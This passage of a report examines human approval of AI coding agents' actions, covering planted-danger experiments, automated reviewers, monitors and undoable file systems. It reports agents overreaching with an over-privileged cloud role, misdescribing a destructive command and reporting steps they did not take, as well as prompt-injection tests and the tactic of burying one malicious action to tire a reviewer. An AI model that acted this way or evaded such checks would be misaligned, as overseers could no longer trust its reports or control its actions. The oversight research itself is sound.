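Broad interpreter rules and bypass mode offer neither information nor protection. A person could add an isolated environment or careful checks afterwards, and some interviewees did limit certain tools and credentials while giving blanket approval. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that this is not the general pattern. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards the researchers asked about. This result needs confirmation, because the survey relied on volunteers' own reports and the researchers discarded 380 of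 583 submissions, mostly for being answered too quickly.

When approvers change the prompts, they mostly remove interruptions. The improvements come largely from checks and limits outside the prompts. The Canadian operators, by contrast, often adapted their alarms to get more information, for example by setting temporary alarms. An approver can require a prompt for particular commands, but many important effects, such as a script reading a password file, never appear in the command that triggers the prompt.

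## Experiments on whether approvers catch dangerous actions, 2026

Company logs do not show how many of an agent's requests are bad, so experimenters have planted bad requests and measured how often people refuse them. In experiments from the second half of 2026, the share refused ranged from about one in seven to three in four.

### One dangerous command in each session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's August 2026 article on making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

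Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent.

Anthropic adds that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

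| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. This is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone would have stopped.

A second check is most useful when it catches what the other one misses. Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed, perhaps because the allowed commands also looked less alarming to people. These testers answered every prompt, however. People might read requests more carefully if they saw only the few that a reviewer was unsure about, but the experiment did not test this.

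Control room engineers would credit such an approver with very little risk reduction. Refusing 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.2, far below the factor of ten in HSE's simpler rules. If an approver with this refusal rate reviewed 200 actions a week, and one in a thousand was seriously damaging, they would approve about nine seriously damaging actions a year.

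Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. In ordinary use, where most prompts are probably harmless, people refuse about 3 per cent of all Claude Code's prompts. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differ, but such a small difference between the late-session rate and the ordinary one is what one would expect if most of the testers had stopped reading the prompts.

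Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Anthropic does not say what determined when the command appeared. Only testers who had answered 50 prompts could receive it after the fiftieth, and people who click quickly reach that point sooner. Part of the fall may reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

### Would real users do better?

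The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they lacked the reason a programmer has to stop a command that would delete her only copy of a project. Research on visual search suggests that incentives help to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the researchers distributed rewards unequally among the targets, but how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward did.

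But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. They could have assumed the evaluation was about their code, which would have given them little reason to study the prompts. It is also unclear how many could readily understand a shell command, since they are described as professional testers in the article's text but as developers in the caption on Anthropic's chart.

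The company had an interest in the result because it was replacing manual approval as the default and cited the experiment as a reason. The counts may still be right, but the article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In practice the reviewer is more selective, since only about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block.

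The 89 per cent also applies only to the kind of command used in this experiment. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that auto mode failed to prevent harm in over 60 per cent of dangerous tasks when the command did not show the dangerous code.

Even if real users refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about six in ten.

### Flagged sessions from real use

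Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious from 7 upward on a scale from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a company's live database was an example of harm at level 7.

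Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 of 100,000 sessions in each mode did serious harm, and the systems flagged all of those. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if agents did more in a typical auto mode session, giving the systems more harmless actions to flag. Anthropic does not publish the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions.

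People may also choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. The flagged sessions fit the experiment's results, but they are much weaker evidence because nobody assigned users to a mode at random.

### A day with a simulated assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and sending a calendar invitation.

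The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant asked to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, 44 people decided only on the ten actions that a model had judged in advance to need a person's decision. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, 35 people first wrote their own rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each kind, they could let the assistant act automatically, have it ask first, or never allow it.

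People who decided on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the overreach, and those who worked with the model approved 46.1 per cent. People who had written their own rules approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach they were prompted to decide on.

Most of the people who wrote rules put off decisions until a request was waiting, even though rules let them decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

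Even for private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have stopped both attempts to read private data without blocking anything the tasks required. These people could not have known this when they set the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable. They then approved most of the requests that reached them.

The many "ask" rules explain why this design stopped so little in advance, but not why people with rules approved a larger share of prompts than people without them. Some of that difference arises because people who had chosen "never" were not prompted, so they had no chance to refuse. Across all 245 cases, a count that avoids this problem, 60.4 per cent of the overreach still went ahead, about 20 percentage points more than when people decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after the other groups, but the gap was similar among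 the people in the original random assignment.

The rule-writers may have taken each prompt as a sign that their rules were working, and so examined the request less closely. This is a guess, because Yan did not ask why people approved actions. Yan did, however, ask everyone about similar actions before the simulation. The rule-writers later received prompts for 56 cases of overreach of a kind they had said the assistant should never do, and approved 24.

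People in all three groups reported feeling in control. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study also preferred management by consent because it gave them control, but they then often consented to clearances that contained a conflict.

Approving overreach was not always a mistake, because an assistant can do something useful that nobody requested. When people decided on every action, 88.2 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 20.6 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, they refused about 68 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent when it was included.

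### Why 60 per cent in one experiment and 14 in the other?

People without software backgrounds refused about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions in Yan's experiment, while testers in Anthropic's coding study refused about 14 per cent of the dangerous commands. This is surprising because a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than an unwanted lounge pass. However, the experiments also differed in how rare the bad requests were, how many prompts people received, how readable the prompts were, and whether answering them was the main task.

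In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each. Half of the actions broke an instruction the user had given the agent. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the agent's earlier steps reveal the problem.

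The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different prompt. The first group saw a short description of the action and approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. The second also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3 per cent. The third was given the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps as well, and approved 32.5 per cent. The fourth received the same facts as the third with a statement of what the action would do, linked to the relevant steps, and approved 24.2 per cent.

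| Experiment | Bad requests | What people read | Main task | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Commands | Coding | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description | Reviewing requests | 45% |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 7 of 18 | A plain description | Supervising an assistant | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | Instruction, linked history and effect | Reviewing requests | 76% |

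#### Rarity

Anthropic's testers received one bad request among many harmless ones, while more than a third of the requests in Yan's study were bad. People often miss things that seldom appear. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures for targets, the share that participants missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent as targets became rare.

Later researchers found the same effect in more realistic searches, including mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained searchers, such as radiologists and airport security officers, are affected. It adds that part of the cause can be a habit of movement, in which people who nearly always press the button for "nothing there" start to press it sooner, sometimes before they have found the target.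 Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

Both explanations could apply to someone who has just approved forty harmless commands. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these searches from older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for a signal that soon disappeared. An approval prompt is more like the searches, because it remains until someone answers it. A radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary and still miss a rare tumour, so giving approvers unlimited time would not necessarily make them careful.

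*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists slower responses and a second person searching alongside the first among the remedies that failed in Wolfe's laboratory. Short periods with many targets did help, but they also led people to report more targets that were not there.

Rarity may explain much of the gap between Yan's experiment and Anthropic's. In Wolfe's experiment, it raised misses by 23 percentage points. If it lowered the refusal rate of Yan's participants by the same amount, they would still refuse about 37 per cent of the bad requests. But Wolfe's volunteers missed very little to begin with, so it may be fairer to compare odds. Their odds of missing a target rose nearly sixfold, from 7:93 to 30:70. Yan's participants had odds of about 40:60 of approving a bad request. Multiplying these by the same factor gives a refusal rate of about 21 per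 cent, not far from Anthropic's 14.

These calculations show only that rarity could matter a great deal, because searching a picture differs from reading a command. Stanton's small alarm experiment found no clear effect of how rare the important messages were.

The results from early in Anthropic's sessions are also hard to explain by rarity. People in search experiments learn that targets are rare by seeing a long run of pictures without one. Testers who met the dangerous command early had received few prompts, yet they refused it only about 17 per cent of the time. For rarity to explain this, they would have had to arrive already expecting prompts to be harmless, which is possible because anyone who had used a coding agent before would probably have learned to expect that.

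#### The number of prompts

Fatigue within a session may well explain much of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but it too can't explain the difference between 60 and 17 per cent, because that difference existed before the testers had answered many prompts.

Fewer prompts did not help in Yan's experiment either. The people who decided on every action answered 18 prompts, and they refused more overreach than either group that answered about ten or eleven. All these numbers are small, so the result is weak evidence about someone who answers hundreds of prompts in a day.

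#### Readability

Yan's participants read sentences that anyone can understand, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers read commands, which even a programmer needs some effort to understand.

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence that the content of a prompt matters. Their four groups had the same task, the same number of prompts (12 per person) and the same proportion of unsafe requests. People who saw the fullest prompt approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw the shortest. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8 per cent compared with 91.7), so some of the improvement may be general caution. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could not establish whether the statement of effects was better than the plain log.

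Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, observed 48 people overseeing agents that operated live websites. They concluded that people's interventions depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

Readability still can't explain most of the gap. Even with a short description that left out the relevant history, the volunteers refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, about three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. The testers could also see the danger in the text of the command.

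#### The main task

Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts". Those who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. Volunteers given Hossain's shortest prompt typically took 16 seconds. In both experiments, responding to the requests was almost all that participants had to do.

Anthropic's testers were there to code, and each approval prompt interrupted them. This could explain why they did badly from the start, before a long session could tire them or teach them that bad requests were rare. Their situation also resembles real use of a coding agent much more closely than Yan's experiment does.

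A study of finished code helps show what happens when checking competes with other work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in a third it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in a third it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

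Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. Bad work was common in this study and there were only six tasks, so neither rarity nor a long series of requests explains the misses. They were partly due to the difficulty of the faults, as the share fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. But participants who missed a fault had usually stopped early, after 5.8 minutes on average, compared with 10.8 for those who fixed it. In 79 per cent of the failures, participants were confident that the code met every requirement.

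A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers found no overall improvement after a visible failure, so this pattern needs a larger study.

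None of these researchers varied the main task while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic could test this fairly easily by telling half its testers that their job was to review the agent's commands. Until someone does, the most plausible explanation for the 14 per cent is that the testers were busy with something else and already expected prompts to be harmless. Hard-to-read commands probably made this worse, and long sessions lowered the rate further.

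### The first and fifth predictions

The first prediction was that as prompts multiply, approvers will answer them just to clear them, and will approve a dangerous request that looks like the others. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 per cent of testers approved a dangerous request, which strongly supports the second part of the prediction. The decline over a session supports the first part, though different people received the command at different times.

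However, the prediction gave too much weight to the number of prompts, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The operators at Milford Haven missed their most important alarm after hours of distracting alarms, whereas approvers seem to miss a dangerous command after very few routine prompts. Cutting the number of prompts may therefore help less than the history of alarm floods suggests, unless approvers also have a reason to read the remaining ones.

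The fifth prediction was that approvers will catch requests with the wrong aim more often than requests with the right aim but wrong details. Claude Code's logs are consistent with this. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which mostly describe aims, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions, which consist mostly of details.

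That users reject plans more often than commands is good evidence that they engage with plans, but weak evidence that they are better at finding mistakes in them, because nobody knows how many of the plans or commands were wrong. A user may reject a sound plan to add a requirement, but seldom has a similar reason to reject a command that runs tests. Plans also appear less often than commands, and at a time when the user expects to make a decision.

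The experiments fit the prediction only loosely. In Yan's study, the overreach consisted of wrong aims, and people who decided on every action caught 60 per cent of it. In Dissanayake's study, the hidden faults were wrong details in work that people had asked for, and participants caught 39 per cent of them. The studies differ in many other ways, which could explain the gap.

Anthropic's result fits the fifth prediction poorly. Few testers refused the clearly dangerous command, though its aim was presumably wrong too. People can notice a wrong aim only if they read the request. Olson and Sarter's pilots were paying attention to their clearances, so their difficulty with details may apply mainly to approvers who are still paying attention. None of the experiments gave the same people both wrong aims and wrong details with equally serious consequences, so the prediction remains plausible but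 untested.

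## New ways to ask for approval, 2026

People who are busy with something else approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown. In 2026, companies and researchers tried to rely less on such approvals. Some handed routine checks to a second model, and others changed when the approver gets a request or how much explanation the request includes.

### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a model called the classifier takes over most of the approver's work. The agent can read and search files without a check, and do anything that a narrow allow rule covers. It can also edit files in the project, since the programmer can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier checks all other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

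The classifier first makes a quick decision without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material and reasons through the decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions. In the earlier example, the programmer's agent described a command as "Delete logs older than 30 days" when it would have deleted her product photos too. The description reassured her, but the classifier would have to judge the command without it. The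 classifier also wouldn't receive a listing of the folder, so it might lack evidence that the photos were there.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code sends the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended.

This arrangement also spares the person most of the false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March, the classifier would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false alarms. A control room operator would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong that often. When the classifier blocks an agent, the agent tries another way, so the person seldom has to do anything.

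Auto mode also suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule allowing every command that starts with `python`. Commands allowed by these rules would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. While auto mode is on, this reverses some of the gradual loosening described in the third prediction, although Anthropic warns that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

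In March the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any danger that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Unlike Olson and Sarter's pilots, who consented to things they had not understood, these users had not consented to the dangerous action.

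Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Its August experiment suggests that few people do, since the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier by giving it more information about the project it is protecting. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, this change reduced the share of attacks that the classifier missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

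Automated review can catch wrong details as well as wrong aims. In one session at Anthropic, Claude's task was to set up read-only access to billing records, but it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked it. According to the fifth prediction, people are likely to miss a wrong detail like this when the aim is right.

### How far automated review has spread

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It left the mode optional at first for large companies and for people who use Claude through cloud providers. By 28 September, auto mode was the default in Claude Code from version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps within about a week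 for individual and team subscribers. By 23 November, it was the default on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* by the developer Ganglani (2026).

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both in July 2026. The testers used 72 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and tried each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review.

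These results are better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 per cent of the time against the Claude models. Auto-review cut the success rate by about 70 per cent, whereas auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

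Some people who use auto mode every day switch it off for certain work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three Anthropic customers. One at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

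Anthropic published these interviews to promote the product, so the three are probably not typical. But their habits make sense. They keep control of actions that are hard to reverse or affect someone else, and leave the rest to the classifier.

### Asking a tired reviewer less often

A design can also keep the human approver but send them fewer requests. If reviewing is tiring, each unnecessary request makes it less likely that the next important one will get proper attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. A program called the guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a chosen threshold to a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then gets worse with each one. If n is the number of requests so far and C is the person's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

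r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 60 per cent by the 45th request and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and 10 of them, evenly spread, are dangerous. If the guard sends all 100 to the person, the person catches about 56 per cent of the dangerous ones on average, so 4.4 of the 10 get through. Now suppose the guard sends only the 40 that look riskiest, and these include 9 of the dangerous ones. The person is fresher and catches 94 per cent of those 9, missing about 0.5. The guard has also let one through, so about 1.5 get through in total. The person reviews 40 actions instead of 100, and about three fewer dangerous actions go ahead.

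The gain depends on how well the guard sorts the actions. If the 40 requests included only 5 of the 10 dangerous actions, about 5.3 would get through, which is more than if every action were sent for approval. In this example, the shorter list is safer only if the guard finds at least 6 of the 10.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge, with a language model scoring most of the difficult ones:

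| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the model, if the guard sends 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. If the guard sends 26 per cent, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

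Turan simulated the reviewer rather than studying people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the numbers chosen to describe how the reviewer tires. In the model, a fresh reviewer also catches every dangerous action, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. A reviewer who starts at that rate will let through at least 8 in 10 dangerous actions, however few requests the guard sends. The model may describe someone who reviews requests as a job and starts the day alert, but it fits a programmer with other work to do much less well.

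### Asking about a plan, or partway through a task

Approving a plan lets a person make one decision about work that may take dozens of commands. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single actions, so they are evidently reading the plans. But they may be objecting to the approach rather than to any danger. To measure how well people watch for danger, a researcher would have to plant a harmful step in some plans and count how many people objected to that step.

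Even someone who reads an agent's plan carefully can't catch an error that the agent makes later. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began by watching eight people use real agents. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it did. For example, an agent booking a trip listed the step "click July 4th", but the screen showed 9 July.

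In three sessions with the cooking game Overcooked, people noticed that something had gone wrong but failed to find the original error. They expected the agent to correct itself because it had carried on. Similarly, when the photocopier in Suchman's study moved on to the next step, users took that as a sign that the last one was fine.

Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a method for choosing when the agent should stop and ask during a task. It weighs the time a person needs for a check against the time they would probably lose by finding an error later. In one of their tasks, an agent adds items to a shopping cart in eight steps and gets each step right 87.5 per cent of the time, so it has a 34 per cent chance of finishing without an error. If the first step is wrong, the agent has to repeat all eight steps when the user checks only at the end, but just four when the user checks after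 the fourth. At 20 seconds a step, the earlier check saves 80 seconds.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played Overcooked. They finished in 229 seconds on average when they checked during the task, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. Thirty-nine of them preferred the checks during the task. The saving was about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent longer. This is a good reason to ask people early, while a correction still takes little time.

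The experiment measured time and preferences, not how often people would catch a dangerous action. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. Most believed that the extra checks helped prevent harmful errors, but airline pilots had also felt in control under management by consent. The method also counts only time, so an email to the wrong person would count as a few seconds of rework. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting factors such as money and risk, and making some checks compulsory.

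### Showing what an action would lead to

In their experiment, Hossain and colleagues found that people approved the fewest unsafe requests when the prompt stated what the action would do, given everything the agent had done before. To produce these statements, they built a monitor that records what the agent reads and writes. When the agent makes a new file from older ones, the monitor labels the new file with all its sources.

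In the example of the auditor who should receive only summary totals, the monitor links `report.csv` to the detailed invoice rows, even though the file's name doesn't reveal them. When the agent asks to send the file, the prompt shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The person can open the records behind that note and decides whether sending the file would break the restriction.

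In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless ones. When Hossain and colleagues blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess, without asking a person, attacks that caused harm through one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. They therefore suggest blocking the clear cases automatically and asking a person only when the monitor lacks evidence.

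There is less evidence that the statement itself helps, since people who saw it did not do clearly better than those who got the same facts as a plain log. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain.

Longer prompts also take more time to read. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16 with the shortest. Someone who answers 200 prompts a week would spend nearly two hours on the fullest prompts and less than one on the shortest. A confident statement could also mislead people if the monitor had made a mistake. Hossain and colleagues want to test this next by showing people incorrect statements.

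### Letting people undo the work

Approvers might not need to judge so much in advance if they could reverse whatever the agent did. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, built a file system called YoloFS for this purpose. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. At the end, the user gets a list of every file the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and the user, not the agent, decides whether to keep the changes.

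With YoloFS, the programmer who wanted to delete old logs would see her product photos in the list of deleted files and could discard the changes, even if she had missed the faulty path in the command. The list also covers files outside the project, which ordinary version control misses and where much of the reported damage occurred.

YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. In a test, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks that had hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, and the user had fewer decisions to make.

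YoloFS asks the user for approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. Its rules apply to files rather than commands, so a script can't bypass them by reading the same file with a different program. If a harmless-looking build command tries to read the user's login key, the prompt names the key.

YoloFS only protects files, so it can't recall an email or restore a row that the agent has deleted from a remote database. The user still has to read the final list, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed only skimmed such lists. But the list at least gives users a chance to see a deletion that the original command might not have revealed.

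### Keeping the approver able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better prompts will not be enough, because using agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They want companies to treat the approver's attention and skill as something to maintain, and list ways to do it. Their proposals include:

- Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. A programmer might have to write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
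- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Several people can also share the supervision of a long or risky task.
- Skill upkeep means regularly doing the underlying work without AI, so that people can still recognise a mistake in it.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the approver catches them. Airport security managers test screeners in the same way, using stored pictures of weapons. An approver who missed several errors could take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge people's performance.

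Some of these measures would be awkward for the people who most often approve agents' actions. A programmer working alone has nobody to rotate with. Mitchell and colleagues also think the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its work goes ahead, but the approver is usually the person who wants the task done. Friction is easier to add, but people may dislike it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance. They draw their proposals mostly from research on other kinds of automation and do not test them on people who approve agents' actions.

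### Does automated review free attention or wear away skill?

The argument that oversight depends on practice conflicts with the case for auto mode on what happens to a person who no longer makes the routine decisions. Mitchell and colleagues do not criticise auto mode directly. They cite Anthropic's description of it only as evidence of approval fatigue, and their own list includes automatic checks for anything that requires no judgement.

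Anthropic argues that people were paying little attention to those decisions anyway, so a classifier can make them and leave people free for the important ones. The engineer at Gusto who checks every action on live systems is an example of how this could work. He can be that careful partly because he isn't answering prompts all day.

The opposing view is that people need to make routine decisions to stay ready for the important ones. Bainbridge made a similar argument about operators who seldom run a process themselves. Routine prompts, however tedious, also tell the approver what the agent is doing. Losing that kind of information may have slowed the operators in the 1989 simulator study, where a new display removed most of their alarms.

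Auto mode is open to this objection when it returns to manual approval, which happens after the classifier has blocked several actions. By then the agent is probably having trouble, and the person may not have looked at the session for an hour. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

But keeping the old prompts would not solve this problem, because someone who presses yes without reading learns little about the session and gets no practice in judging commands. A good summary of the agent's work could help a returning approver catch up, and practice without the agent could maintain their skill. Neither requires a prompt for every command, so a company could combine automated review with most of what Mitchell and colleagues propose.

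The two sides do disagree about friction. Anthropic presents fewer interruptions as one of auto mode's main benefits, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want to keep some because they make people stop and think. A long experiment could test whether auto mode makes programmers worse at catching dangerous actions. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to use auto mode, manual approval, or auto mode with regular practice and occasional deliberate friction. After six months, everyone would do the same task with manual approval, and the researchers would plant a few dangerous actions in it. If the programmers who had used plain auto mode caught as many as the others, there would be much less reason to worry about lost skill. If they caught fewer than the group with practice and friction, companies would have a reason to accept some of the interruptions that auto mode removes.

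## Where agent approval differs from control-room work

A programmer approving commands on a laptop seems to have little in common with a refinery operator watching an alarm list. Two newer kinds of workplace fall somewhere between them. In security operations centres, analysts decide which alarms about a computer network need action. In remote assistance rooms, staff answer questions sent by driverless cars.

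### Security operations centres

Security software raises an alarm when network activity looks like an attack, and an analyst has to decide whether it is one. Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and his fellow computer scientists tried for years to understand this work through interviews and short visits. They then asked the anthropologist Michael Wesch to train computer science students in fieldwork, and the students took jobs as analysts. According to *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, the students kept a daily journal of facts rather than opinions and discussed it every week with the research team.

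*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015) reports on six months in one company's centre. It traces analysts' burnout to vicious circles. For example, managers don't trust an unskilled analyst with access to sensitive systems. Without access she can't investigate anything difficult, so she stays unskilled. The model also fitted field notes from a university's centre.

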